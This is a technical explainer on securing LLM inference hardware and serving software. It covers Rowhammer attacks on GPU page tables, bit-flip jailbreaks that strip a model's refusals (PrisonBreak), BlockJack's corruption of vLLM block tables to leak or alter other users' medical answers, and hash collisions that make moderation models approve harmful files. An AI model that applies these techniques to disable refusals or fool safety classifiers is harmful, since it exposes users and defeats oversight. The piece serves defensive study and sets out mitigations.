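Page tables don't erase data left by an earlier program, and some fast on-chip memory isn't managed in pages at all. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf disclosed *LeftoverLocals*, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small on-chip memory between one process's kernel and the next. Language models pass intermediate results through this memory, so another program on the same GPU could read the leftover data and reconstruct a chatbot's answers.

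Apple fixed the flaw in some of its newer chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination issued updates. AMD announced a mode that clears the memory between processes, but administrators have to switch it on. The flaw let attackers read data but not change it, so it threatened the secrecy of conversations but not the integrity of safety-relevant state. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected. In their GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues also saw NVIDIA's software overwrite ordinary GPU memory with zeros after a process freed it.

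A different gap exists inside a single GPU process. A kernel runs as thousands of parallel *threads*. Each thread is supposed to have private memory for its variables and its return addresses, which tell it where to continue after a function call. *CAMI* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 finding that the hardware does not fully enforce this privacy. Each thread's private memory also has an ordinary virtual address, and any thread in the process that works out that address can access the memory. A thread can then replace another thread's return address and so control which code that thread runs next.

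CAMI adds the owning thread's identifier to each page table entry, along with a flag that turns on the ownership check. When a thread accesses memory, a new circuit attaches the thread's identifier to the request. After the MMU translates the address, a comparator checks this identifier against the owner's, and a mismatch stops the thread's warp. A page of private memory keeps the same owner from allocation to release, so the GPU doesn't have to keep discarding outdated TLB entries.

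Lan and colleagues tested CAMI in a simulator of NVIDIA's Volta design, where it blocked attempts to overwrite another thread's variable, read its secret and replace its return address. Eight benchmark programs ran 1.3% slower on average and 4.7% slower in the worst case. The benchmarks were small scientific programs, so the slowdown for a language model is unknown. The paper also leaves open how much memory CAMI would use. An entry can record only one owner, so threads can't keep private data on the same page. The simulated GPU has 80 processing units. If each unit ran 2,048 threads and each thread had one 4 KB private page, those pages would take up 640 MB.

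CAMI's main limitation for inference is that it leaves the flag off for ordinary GPU memory, which holds the weights and the KV cache. The check would therefore miss the vLLM flaw in which an out-of-range stop token caused a write past the end of a GPU buffer. CAMI would make it harder to use such a bug to take control of a kernel, but it doesn't separate tenants and explicitly excludes attacks on the memory chips.

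### How one flipped bit redirects a page

All these checks rely on the memory chips returning what the GPU wrote to them. DRAM, the type of memory used on GPUs and servers, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and a large group of rows that share circuitry forms a *bank*. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row at a fixed interval. For GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs, the interval is 32 milliseconds.

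The chip must activate a row to read data from it, and each activation slightly disturbs nearby rows. *Rowhammer* exploits this disturbance. If a program activates a row often enough before the next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that this took at least 12,300 to 15,800 activations on four NVIDIA workstation cards. The MMU allows these accesses because the program reads only its own memory.

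Manufacturers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have found access patterns that overload them.

A flip in a page table entry can move a whole page. Number the bits of the page-frame number from 0. Bit *n* is worth 2ⁿ pages of 4 KB, so flipping it moves the mapping by

2ⁿ × 4 KB.

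Suppose an entry maps a program's page to frame 448. Bit 9 of 448 is 0. If it flips to 1, the frame number becomes 448 + 512 = 960, and the same virtual address now leads to memory 512 × 4 KB = 2 MB further on. Higher bits move the page further:

| Flipped bit of the frame number | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 KB |
| 9 | 2 MB |
| 12 | 16 MB |
| 18 | 1 GB |
| 23 | 32 GB |

The driver mostly allocates GPU memory in 2 MB frames and also keeps page tables in 2 MB regions. A flip in bits 0 to 8 leaves the mapping in the same frame, where it will often reach only more of the program's own data. A flip in bit 9 or higher moves the mapping to a different frame, which may contain page tables or another process's data. If it contains the attacker's own page table, the attacker can edit its entries with ordinary writes and point them at any memory on the card. The MMU still checks every access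 against the table, but the read-only and privilege bits are stored in those same entries, so the attacker can change them too.

GPUBreach found 34 flips in the six banks tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, but only nine could be used this way. Those nine moved a mapping by between 16 MB and 32 GB.

### From damaged models to control of the server

GPUHammer, published in 2025 by a University of Toronto team, produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card. The attack corrupted another tenant's data but not page tables. A single flip in a model's weights cut its accuracy from 80% to 1%, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*.

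Three attacks on GPU page tables followed in 2026. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave the attacker control of the CPU's memory as well as the GPU's, but both needed the IOMMU to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that this is the default BIOS setting. With the IOMMU off, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can set the aperture bits to main memory and write almost anywhere in it.

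GPUBreach also works with the IOMMU on, when the GPU can reach only the main-memory buffers the driver has set aside for it. The management processor uses some of these buffers to report events to the driver. The driver treats these messages as written by trusted parts of the GPU, and Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where it uses values from them without checking. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write false values in these buffers. One false length made the driver copy too much data and overwrite other kernel memory, which gave the attacker *root*, the Linux account with full control of the machine.

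The IOMMU kept the GPU within the buffers it was allowed to use, but the driver undid that protection because it used the data it read without checking it. The attack also requires that ECC be off and that the attacker already know certain kernel addresses, which Lin and colleagues assume would come from a separate leak. Preparation took about three hours for each usable flip, but the attacker then needed less than 20 seconds to gain control of the card's memory.

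GPUThor, by another University of Toronto team that includes several members of GPUBreach's, produced far more flips than earlier attacks and was the first GPU attack to succeed with ECC on. This table shows the average number of flips per bank that Lin and colleagues report in the GPUThor paper for the RTX A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per bank | Protection on during the attack | Result |
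|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | None needed defeating | Model accuracy collapsed |
| GeForge | 2.2 | None | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | IOMMU | Control of the host |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | None | Control of the host |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | ECC and IOMMU | Control of the host |

The counts come from different experiments, so they don't give an exact ranking. For GDDRHammer, TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports 129 flips per bank instead of 94.8. By either count, GPUThor produced over a hundred times as many. On an A6000 with ECC off, the whole page-table attack took about one minute with GPUThor, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method of producing flips.

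### Changing refusals, code and secrets

A flip in a weight can be harmless or disastrous depending on which bit it hits. BF16, a common number format for weights, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Flips in the exponent generally do the most damage, as *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) explains. Take a weight of 0.5:

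- Flipping the highest fraction bit changes it to 0.75.
- Flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5.
- Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, which gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

The last of these values dominates every sum it enters, so a single flip can ruin a model. Operators would probably notice if a model suddenly produced nonsense.

A model that only stopped refusing requests would be harder to spot. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2025) showed that at most 25 chosen bit flips could jailbreak a language model, making it answer requests it had been trained to refuse. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy et al., 2026) notes that the PrisonBreak team also carried out the attack with real Rowhammer flips in GPU memory. The attacker doesn't need a special prompt. The flips affect everyone who uses the copy in memory but leave the file on disk unchanged.

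Twenty-five is tiny compared with the 128 billion bits in a BF16 model with eight billion weights. Wang and colleagues point out that trained networks tolerate many random flips, so an attacker has to find particular bits that sit in vulnerable cells. GPUHammer's rate on the A6000 is about one vulnerable bit in 540 million. GPUThor's is about one in 75,000, which makes that search much easier.

An attacker who controls the page tables avoids this obstacle, because they can write any value to any weight. In the GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues instead attacked the GPU's code, changing a single branch instruction, out of 5,436 candidates, in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image classifiers that used the library fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is what random guessing among their 1,000 categories would achieve. Their running time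 changed by less than 7%.

Lin and colleagues call this attack stealthy because checking the weights would reveal nothing wrong. The term fits the method better than the result, since anyone using the classifiers would see that they no longer worked. A guard model, which is also a classifier, might be a more worrying target. If its errors ran in one direction, it could let forbidden text through while the main model worked normally. The GPUBreach experiments did not test this.

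The attack also let Lin and colleagues read the weights of a running language model and recover a cryptographic key from another process in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The success rate for key recovery was low because each key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond.

Other tables in GPU memory are vulnerable to the same kind of redirection. Wang and colleagues used it on the serving framework's block table to make one user's request read another user's KV cache.

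### What ECC corrects and what it misses

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising customers to enable ECC, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports. In its *GPUHammer* notice, AMD likewise pointed to the ECC feature on its GDDR6 cards. On NVIDIA's workstation cards, ECC takes up 6.25% of memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, so some operators leave it off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

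The ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit and detect two. The GPUThor experiments indicate that it adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. The check byte is chosen so that any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four places, which leads to three cases:

1. After one flip, the stored bits are one change away from the correct combination and at least three away from every other. The hardware can safely undo the flip.
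2. After two flips, the stored bits are two changes away from the correct combination and may be equally close to a wrong one. The hardware reports an error that it can't correct.
3. After three flips, the stored bits may be only one change away from a wrong combination. The hardware then flips a fourth bit, reports a successful correction and returns false data.

Lin and colleagues observed all three cases. With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte units, across four banks on each of four cards. They could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider didn't offer the setting. With ECC on, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one triple flip that ECC silently miscorrected, across four of the A6000's banks.

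An attacker could exploit even a detected error, because the GPU took up to 10 milliseconds to stop its kernels after a double flip, and they could still use the corrupted data during that time. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for changing a page table entry. With the IOMMU off, the attacker needed less than a millisecond to gain root. With the IOMMU on, the attack went through the driver, which took too long to finish before the kernels stopped, so it relied on the triple flip, after which the GPU kept running normally.

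The evidence that GPUThor defeats ECC and the IOMMU together comes from one triple flip on one card with no other tenants. Finding suitable flips without triggering the card's defences took about four days. The result shows that the combination can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed on a different card.

Crashing a card is much easier. On the A6000 with ECC enabled, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every process on the GPU until the GPU was reset. They estimate that this would cause about 5.5 hours of downtime a day at typical cloud recovery times. NVIDIA's server cards from the A100 onwards can confine such an error to the program that triggered it, but this doesn't protect against triple flips that ECC fails to detect.

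NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. In a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, NVIDIA advises operators to enable ECC and the IOMMU together, because ECC alone is not a complete defence and a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem. NVIDIA also claims that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. "Limit" is the safer word, because GPUBreach and GPUThor both reached root with the IOMMU on.

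OSG's summary also recommends watching for corrected errors, unexpected resets and retired memory rows. Hammering tends to produce many corrected errors before it produces a combination of bit flips that an attacker can use, so a sudden rise in corrected errors is a good warning sign. However, the error counter on the tested cards became unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip doesn't cause the card to retire the row.

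### Protecting page tables, weights and code

ECC tries to repair flips wherever they occur. Another approach is to keep page tables away from memory that users control, so that an attacker cannot hammer the rows next to them. NVIDIA's driver already places a process's first page tables well away from its data, but once the first 2 MB region fills up, the driver takes new regions from the same pool as user data. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues propose keeping page tables and user data permanently separate.

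The reserved region should take little memory. Even if a process mapped all 48 GB of an A6000 in 4 KB pages, it would need about 12.6 million entries of 8 bytes each, or 96 MB, which is 0.2% of the card. The driver would also need to refuse further mappings when the region was full. Lin and colleagues note that the MMU's own lookups could still cause the hammering, but they expect the GPU's slow memory access to make that difficult.

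GPUBreach also depends on *unified virtual memory*, a feature that moves pages automatically between the CPU and GPU. Operators could switch it off, as some virtual GPU products already do, but programs that rely on it would lose functionality. If operators restricted it to 2 MB pages, the attack would need more memory than most GPUs have, but the delay when a program accesses a page in the other processor's memory would be up to 256 times as long.

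NVIDIA could protect the host by changing the driver to copy each message from the GPU to a private buffer and check every length and position before using it. This would close the route that GPUBreach used to get past the IOMMU, but the attacker would still control the GPU's own memory. A cryptographic checksum on each page table entry would prevent that too, because the MMU could reject a corrupted entry before using it. Researchers have designed such schemes for CPUs, but GPU makers would have to build them into new hardware. Memory chips that count the activations of every row could prevent the flips themselves.

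An operator can detect changes to the weights by computing a checksum after loading the model and recomputing it at intervals. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, a simple checksum needs about as much memory traffic as generating one token, because both require reading every weight from memory. The check should run often, since a changed model can answer many requests between checks. It also needs to cover GPU code, which the cuBLAS attack altered without changing any weights. But users normally can't inspect code in GPU memory, and if the checking program runs on the GPU, an attacker with full write access could alter it too.

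### Data-centre GPUs

Large language models mostly run on data-centre GPUs, many of which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. No published attack appears to have flipped bits in a GPU's HBM. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on an A30, which uses the older HBM2, and found no flips. NVIDIA recommends data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. Newer HBM has error correction built into the memory chips, though multiple flips could in principle defeat that too.

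The lack of a demonstrated attack is weak evidence that a GPU's memory is immune. Researchers have produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips on laboratory equipment, so that type of memory has the underlying weakness. GPUThor also found no flips on the A10, L4 and L40, which use GDDR6 like the vulnerable workstation cards, but Lin and colleagues suggest that these chips may have different internal defences and need a different access pattern. On the A6000, a better pattern raised the count from two flips per bank to more than 14,000 within about a year.

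## The block table that assigns KV cache memory to requests

GPU page tables separate one process from another, but a serving framework normally handles many tenants' requests inside a single process. There, the *block table* determines which parts of the KV cache each request reads. It works like a page table, except that the framework maintains it and no hardware checks it. A single wrong entry can make the model answer a request using another tenant's text.

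### Why frameworks divide the cache into blocks

A request's KV cache grows with every token, and the framework can't know in advance how long an answer will be. The cache also takes a lot of memory. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that OPT-13B needs 800 KB per token, because it stores two vectors of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number. Shi and colleagues' figure of 400 KB is half this, perhaps because it counts only one of the two vectors.

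Earlier frameworks reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, large enough for the longest possible answer. Most answers were far shorter, so much of the memory stayed empty. Kwon and colleagues measured these systems and found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held data for actual tokens.

*PagedAttention* applies the idea of pages from virtual memory to the KV cache. It divides the cache into blocks that each hold the same number of tokens, and gives a request a new block only when its last one is full. Each request therefore wastes less than one block. vLLM's default is 16 tokens per block, because smaller blocks make poor use of the GPU's parallel circuits and larger ones leave more memory empty.

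Looking up the blocks made the attention step 20% to 26% slower than in FasterTransformer, an earlier framework. But the server could process many more requests at once, and its total output was two to four times that of earlier systems. By 2024, PagedAttention had become an industry norm, according to the survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024).

### From a token's position to its place in memory

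Each request has a row in the block table. Let *B* be the number of tokens per block, *p* a token's position in the request, counted from 0, and *T* the request's row. The framework finds the token's keys and values in three steps:

block index = ⌊*p* / *B*⌋

slot within the block = *p* mod *B*

physical block = *T*[⌊*p* / *B*⌋]

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and mod gives the remainder after division.

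Suppose *B* is 16 and a request's row is [7, 2]. Positions 0 to 15 are in physical block 7, and positions 16 to 31 are in physical block 2. For position 20, the block index is ⌊20 / 16⌋ = 1 and the slot is 20 mod 16 = 4. Entry 1 of the row is 2, so the GPU reads slot 4 of physical block 2.

The row's second entry, 2, is 10 in binary. If its lowest bit flips, it becomes 11, which is 3, so the row becomes [7, 3] and position 20 leads to slot 4 of block 3. If block 3 belongs to another tenant, the model continues its answer with up to 16 tokens of that tenant's text in place of the request's own. The other tenant's row and cached data don't change.

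Several rows can legitimately contain the same block number. Two requests with the same system prompt might have the rows [7, 2] and [7, 5], with the prompt in block 7. The framework counts how many requests use each block and returns a block to the free pool only when its count reaches zero. If a request needs to write to a shared block, the framework first makes a private copy for that request, a technique called *copy-on-write*. A mistake in this bookkeeping can let one request overwrite a system prompt that other requests are still using.

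The GPU's memory hardware can't detect such a mistake. The framework obtains the whole cache from NVIDIA's software as a single allocation and divides it into blocks, so the MMU lets the serving process read and write both block 2 and block 3. *vAttention* (2024) points out that PagedAttention makes the serving system responsible for the mapping. The framework's GPU kernels access whichever blocks the row lists.

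### BlockJack: changing a row through a hardware fault

BlockJack, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, exploits the lack of a hardware check. The attacker sends ordinary requests to the service and runs an unprivileged program on the same physical machine. The program uses Rowhammer to flip a bit in the block table, so a customer who can only send prompts couldn't carry out the attack. The operating system and hypervisor work correctly, and the attacker can't see other users' prompts but knows public details of the service, such as its chat template.

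If the attacker makes their own row point to a victim's block, the answer they receive may reveal the victim's text. If they make the victim's row point to one of their own blocks, they can influence the victim's answer. The framework uses the same entry for reading and writing, so if the bit flipped before the request had finished writing its prompt to that block, the request would overwrite the other user's data instead of reading it.

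In one test of disclosure, the victim asked how to treat stage 2 lung cancer and the attacker asked about flu. After the block table was changed, the attacker's answer discussed surgery and chemotherapy for lung cancer. Changing a single entry exposed the victim's text in all seven models tested, which had one to nine billion parameters. But when the attacker's entry pointed to a block of the victim's chat template, the answer shrank to one token and revealed nothing.

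Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could alter a model's answers, using 248 scenarios built from real patients' messages to an online medical service. They replaced each patient's symptoms with the attacker's milder version of the same complaint. One patient described crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats, and the model normally told them to seek medical attention immediately. When the attacker's text about mild chest pain replaced that description, the model suggested food and stress as causes and no longer treated the case as an emergency.

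Five language models judged the answers, and they often disagreed. Depending on the model tested and the judge, 5.2% to 41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the patient's question. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was 5.2% according to one judge and 31.9% according to another. The individual rates are therefore unreliable, but every judge found some such answers from every model.

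An attacker might also replace part of the operator's system prompt, since the block table treats instructions and user text alike. The medical tests replaced only user text, so they don't show how well this would work.

Most of these results came from emulated faults, in which the experimenters' own software overwrote the entry:

| Experiment | Cause of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, seven models, vLLM on a GPU | Software | Victim's text exposed in all seven |
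| Altered medical advice, seven models, vLLM on a GPU | Software | 5.2% to 41.1% less urgent but plausible |
| Both effects, one model, SGLang and Sonar | Software | Both reproduced |
| Disclosure, one model, vLLM on a CPU | Rowhammer | Worked in 3 of 10 campaigns |
| Altered answer, one model, vLLM on a CPU | Rowhammer | Worked in 8 of 10 campaigns |

The Rowhammer campaigns, each limited to 90 minutes, ran on a desktop computer with DDR4 memory known to be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues used a kernel module, which an unprivileged attacker couldn't load, to move the block table onto a vulnerable memory row. A technique that doesn't need the module worked in 36 of 302 attempts, and each attempt took several minutes. They also paused vLLM during the hammering because its memory accesses slowed the attack.

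The campaigns show that a real bit flip has the predicted effect on unmodified vLLM code, but not that an unprivileged attacker could complete the attack on a busy server. Recent versions of vLLM keep the block table in GPU memory by default for many models, and nobody has yet demonstrated the full attack there.

The attacker also has to predict which block the victim will receive. This is fairly easy on a freshly started vLLM server, which hands out block numbers in ascending order. Once the server has used every block, the order depends on all users' earlier requests, and a flip may hit an unintended user or have no useful effect. A busy server with prefix caching probably gets to this point quickly, because vLLM hands out unused blocks before it reuses cached ones.

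The block table is an easier target than the weights in that an attack needs fewer bit flips. PrisonBreak needed up to 25 carefully chosen flips to remove a model's refusals, while BlockJack needs one flip in a much smaller structure. Each entry is a 32-bit number, and in the 512-block cache used for the Rowhammer tests, flipping any of the lowest nine bits made the entry point to another block in the cache.

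### Checking each row against a second record

vLLM's developers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026 and proposed a patch, as did Sonar's. Both patches use *assignment validation*. The framework keeps a separate record in main memory of the blocks it has assigned to each request. Before a kernel uses a row, the framework compares the row with this record and rejects any difference.

In the example above, the record would still contain [7, 2], so the framework would reject [7, 3] before the GPU read block 3. In Wang and colleagues' tests, both patches stopped every corruption and let normal requests through. The checks slow inference somewhat, but the paper gives no figure. A flip between the check and the GPU's read of the entry could presumably still succeed, so that gap should be short.

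Operators can also give each tenant a separate serving instance with its own cache. A wrong block number then leads only to another block in the same tenant's cache. The tenants can no longer share batches or cached prompts, which raises the cost of serving them. Separate instances on the same GPU are still exposed to page-table attacks such as GPUBreach.

### KVGuard: finding bugs that mix up requests

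Bugs in the framework can also break the boundary. In one vLLM bug, outdated entries made unused rows of a batch write into blocks that belonged to active requests. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the bug, and each run made 276 accesses to another request's block. The server did not crash, but 30 of 64 answers differed from the corrected version's.

Another vLLM bug made a request write its new token into a shared block that was meant to be read-only. Every later request that reused the block then read the wrong word. Such a bug could alter a cached system prompt without any attack.

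Ordinary memory checkers miss these errors because each access stays within the cache's single allocation. KVGuard instead keeps a small record for every block. The record lists which requests may read or write the block and which of its slots contain valid data. KVGuard then enforces five rules:

1. The framework may assign only a free block, share only a block in use, and free a block only when a single request still holds it.
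2. Every entry in a request's row must point to a block that the request holds.
3. The GPU's copy of the row must match the CPU's.
4. A GPU kernel may look up only valid entries in the current request's row.
5. The request must have permission for the read or write, and it may not read a slot that nothing has written to since the block was assigned.

KVGuard detected all 29 past bugs Cheong and colleagues had collected from vLLM and SGLang, and it reported nothing when they ran the corrected versions. It also found eight new violations, three in vLLM and five in SGLang. These are better evidence of its value, since its developers didn't already know what to look for. The eight vary in severity. One caused several answers to the same request to receive each other's cached data, while another left a request waiting forever without mixing up any data.

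On an NVIDIA H100 running Qwen 2.5 14B, KVGuard increased the time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. The relative slowdown is far greater for small models, because the checks take a similar time while the model has less to compute. With Llama 3.2 1B, the time per token rose to as much as 3.67 times its normal level, and to 10.84 times with long prompts. The records take up at most 0.11% of the size of the cache.

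Cheong and colleagues intend KVGuard for testing new code, investigating faults and checking a sample of live traffic, and don't recommend it as a permanent guard. It would probably catch many BlockJack faults, because a flipped entry usually points to a block that the request doesn't hold. It wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the serving process. KVGuard runs inside that process, so the attacker could rewrite its records, remove its checks or start a GPU kernel without them. vLLM's assignment record has the same weakness, since the attacker could change both the row and the record.

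### When the cache returns the wrong text

Prefix caching can also return the wrong text even when every row points to an assigned block and every permission is correct. To find reusable blocks quickly, a framework such as vLLM labels each block of tokens with a *hash*, a short number computed from that block and the ones before it. The same words after a different beginning therefore normally get a different hash. If a new request's hash matches a stored one, the framework reuses the stored keys and values.

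A *collision* occurs when two different texts have the same hash. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that vLLM and several other frameworks used fast hash functions that weren't designed to resist deliberate collisions. An attacker who knew the system prompt could prepare a different text with a matching hash and get it into the cache first. Other users' requests would then reuse the attacker's text in place of the operator's instructions. The attacker needs only the normal interface, and finding a collision took about 30 minutes on two CPU cores.

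Wu and colleagues also used collisions to get past safety checks. In one test, a model that reviewed code for malicious packages approved a harmful file because it reused the cached data of a harmless one. Images had a simpler flaw, because vLLM hashed their pixel data but not their dimensions. Two images with the same pixel data but different dimensions therefore counted as identical, and an image-moderation model gave a forbidden picture the result it had already given to an unrecognisable one.

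Four changes address these attacks:

- **A secret random value in the hash.** An attacker can't prepare a collision without knowing this value, often called a salt or seed. Wu and colleagues estimate that finding one by sending requests would cost about $88 million.
- **A cryptographic hash function.** With SHA-256, finding any two texts that collide would take about 2¹²⁸ computations. The change adds 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most 0.2 milliseconds for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.
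- **A complete description of the input.** The hash of an image should cover its dimensions and colours as well as its raw data.
- **A separate label for each tenant.** Including a tenant's identity in the hash prevents tenants from reusing each other's blocks. It also limits timing leaks from shared prefixes, but the server has to compute and store common prompts separately for each tenant.

vLLM first added random values as an option and later offered SHA-256, also as an option. It also changed how it hashes images. An operator therefore needs to check which settings a server actually uses. KVGuard wouldn't detect a collision, because the framework has deliberately given the request permission to read the matching block.

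*Semantic caches* carry a different risk because they store complete answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning. An attacker can plant a harmful answer under a question that resembles one other users are likely to ask. In tests on the caching program GPTCache, Wu and colleagues found that an average of 66% of users' questions retrieved a planted answer. Adding a language model to review each match reduced this to 27%. *LaCache* (2026) argues against relying on filtering the attacker's question, since the attacker can keep rewriting it until it passes. It proposes checking the beginning of the stored answer instead, which the attacker controls only indirectly.

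### What a hardware-checked owner would require

Hardware could enforce the boundary if it had a record of which request owned each block. No published processor design appears to do this for the KV cache, so the requirements below are inferences from how current systems work. Proposed GPU designs such as GPUShield and LMI, which Cheong and colleagues discuss, check that an access stays within its buffer. Because the whole cache is one buffer, they would allow a read from the wrong block.

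Using the GPU's page tables in place of the block table wouldn't be enough to isolate requests either. *vAttention* describes a system that keeps each request's cache in one continuous range of virtual addresses. This leaves no block table to attack, but all the requests still share one process's address space, so the MMU would let a faulty kernel read any request's cache.

The hardware would first need to identify which request each memory access is for. A single kernel processes a whole batch of requests, so the process's identity isn't enough to tell them apart. The GPU would have to attach a request's identity to each group of threads, much as CAMI attaches a thread's identity to accesses to private memory. A trusted component outside the serving framework would have to assign these identities and record each block's owner. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the framework could claim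 to be any tenant.

A single owner per block would also be too simple for shared system prompts, because the hardware would need to let many requests read such a block but let none of them write to it. The ownership records would need protection against bit flips, and they would have to stay with a block when the framework moved it to main memory or another machine.

Hardware that checked owners page by page would also need smaller pages or a different cache layout from the original vLLM design, which can put several tenants' data in one page. In the KVGuard tests, the cache for Llama 3.1 8B held 196,608 tokens in 24 GB, or 128 KB per token. A block of 16 tokens therefore takes 2 MB, the size of a large GPU page. But the original vLLM design stores each layer's data separately, and this model has 32 layers. Each layer's part of a block takes only 64 KB, so one 2 MB page can contain parts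 of 32 blocks belonging to different tenants.

A hijacked kernel could get around even a perfect check on each block by reading a victim's block under the victim's identity and then copying the contents into another tenant's output. To prevent this, the ownership label would have to follow the data after the kernel had read it. GIFT, by Shi and colleagues, takes this approach.

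## Ownership labels that follow user data through GPU kernels

A serving framework launches GPU kernels and specifies which memory they read, so an attacker who takes over the framework can do the same. Page permissions don't prevent the attacker from running a legitimate attention kernel on another user's data, because the kernel is allowed to read that memory. This is a *confused-deputy attack*, in which a program with proper authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

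Shi and colleagues demonstrated such an attack with two users, Alice and Bob, who introduced themselves to a vLLM server at the same time. The compromised framework gave every request the first request's KV cache blocks. The GPU therefore computed Bob's answer from Alice's text, and both users received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!" Unlike BlockJack, the attack needed no flipped bits, and the GPU ran only vLLM's own kernels.

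Flaws that let attackers run code in inference frameworks keep appearing. In July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described one in SGLang, and NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes another in vLLM. Ordinary bugs can also expose one user's data to another. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching fault showed some people the titles of other users' chats.

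*Information flow tracking* records where data came from and carries that record to everything computed from it. Shi and colleagues' system, GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking), applies this to user data in GPU memory. Each label identifies the user who owns the data, and GIFT enforces the rule that private data must have exactly one owner throughout a batch.

### One encryption key per user

GIFT takes direct control of the GPU away from the framework. A separate program, the *monitor*, runs in its own virtual machine and is the only software that operates the GPUs. It offers the framework 32 functions, such as launching a kernel or copying memory. The framework still does the scheduling and batching. A request goes through these steps:

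1. Before the service starts, the monitor registers the kernels that the model needs, and it later refuses to launch any others. It also loads the weights and labels them as parameters, which belong to no user.
2. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor hold.
3. The framework queues and batches the encrypted tokens. When it requests a kernel launch, it tells the monitor whose tokens are in the batch.
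4. The monitor decrypts the tokens with their owners' keys, copies them to GPU memory and records who owns each segment of that memory.
5. Before each launch, the monitor applies a rule for that kernel, which checks the owners of the inputs and labels the outputs.
6. The monitor encrypts each new token with its owner's key and returns it to the framework, which forwards it to the user.

The framework gains no information by reporting the wrong owner in step 3. If it reports Bob's tokens as Alice's, the monitor decrypts them with the wrong key and gets meaningless numbers.

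GIFT encrypts every token separately because the framework has to append new tokens and split long prompts into chunks. If the same token always produced the same ciphertext, an attacker could look for repeated patterns, so the user's device or the monitor pads each 64-bit token to 128 bits with a random value before encrypting it. A special ciphertext marks the end of an answer for the framework.

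This works only while the framework moves tokens without reading them. Filters that search answers for forbidden text and code that recognises tool calls need readable text, so developers would have to move them behind the monitor. That would add to the code that everyone must trust.

### Tracking a batch with two users

Suppose Alice and Bob are both partway through an answer. Alice's text so far is in KV cache blocks 4 and 9, and Bob's is in block 6. In the attention step, the GPU compares a *query* vector for each user's newest token with the stored keys, then uses the results to combine the stored values. The monitor's records change as follows:

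| Segment of GPU memory | Label before attention | Label after attention |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Parameter | Parameter |
| KV blocks 4 and 9 | Alice | Alice |
| KV block 6 | Bob | Bob |
| Query row 0 | Alice | Alice |
| Query row 1 | Bob | Bob |
| Output row 0 | None | Alice |
| Output row 1 | None | Bob |

The sources of output row *i* are query row *i* and every KV block that the block table lists for that request. Writing owner(*s*) for the label of segment *s*, the rule is

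owner(output *i*) = *u*, if owner(*s*) = *u* for every source *s* of row *i*.

If the sources have different owners, the monitor blocks the launch. Here, row 0 uses only Alice's data and row 1 only Bob's, so the launch goes ahead. The next kernel multiplies each row by a weight matrix. Its rule requires the matrix to have the parameter label and gives each output row the same owner as its input row. After the last layer, the monitor encrypts one new token with Alice's key and the other with Bob's.

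If a compromised framework repeats the attack by listing blocks 4 and 9 for Bob's request, the sources of row 1 belong to Bob, Alice and Alice. The monitor therefore refuses the launch before the GPU reads anything.

The attacker might first copy block 4 to an unused block, say block 12, and list block 12 for Bob. The rule for the copying kernel labels block 12 as Alice's, so the attention launch still fails. A permission attached only to block 4 would not have applied to the copy. If the attacker instead submits only Alice's data in both rows, the launch succeeds, but the monitor encrypts both results with Alice's key, so Bob can't read them.

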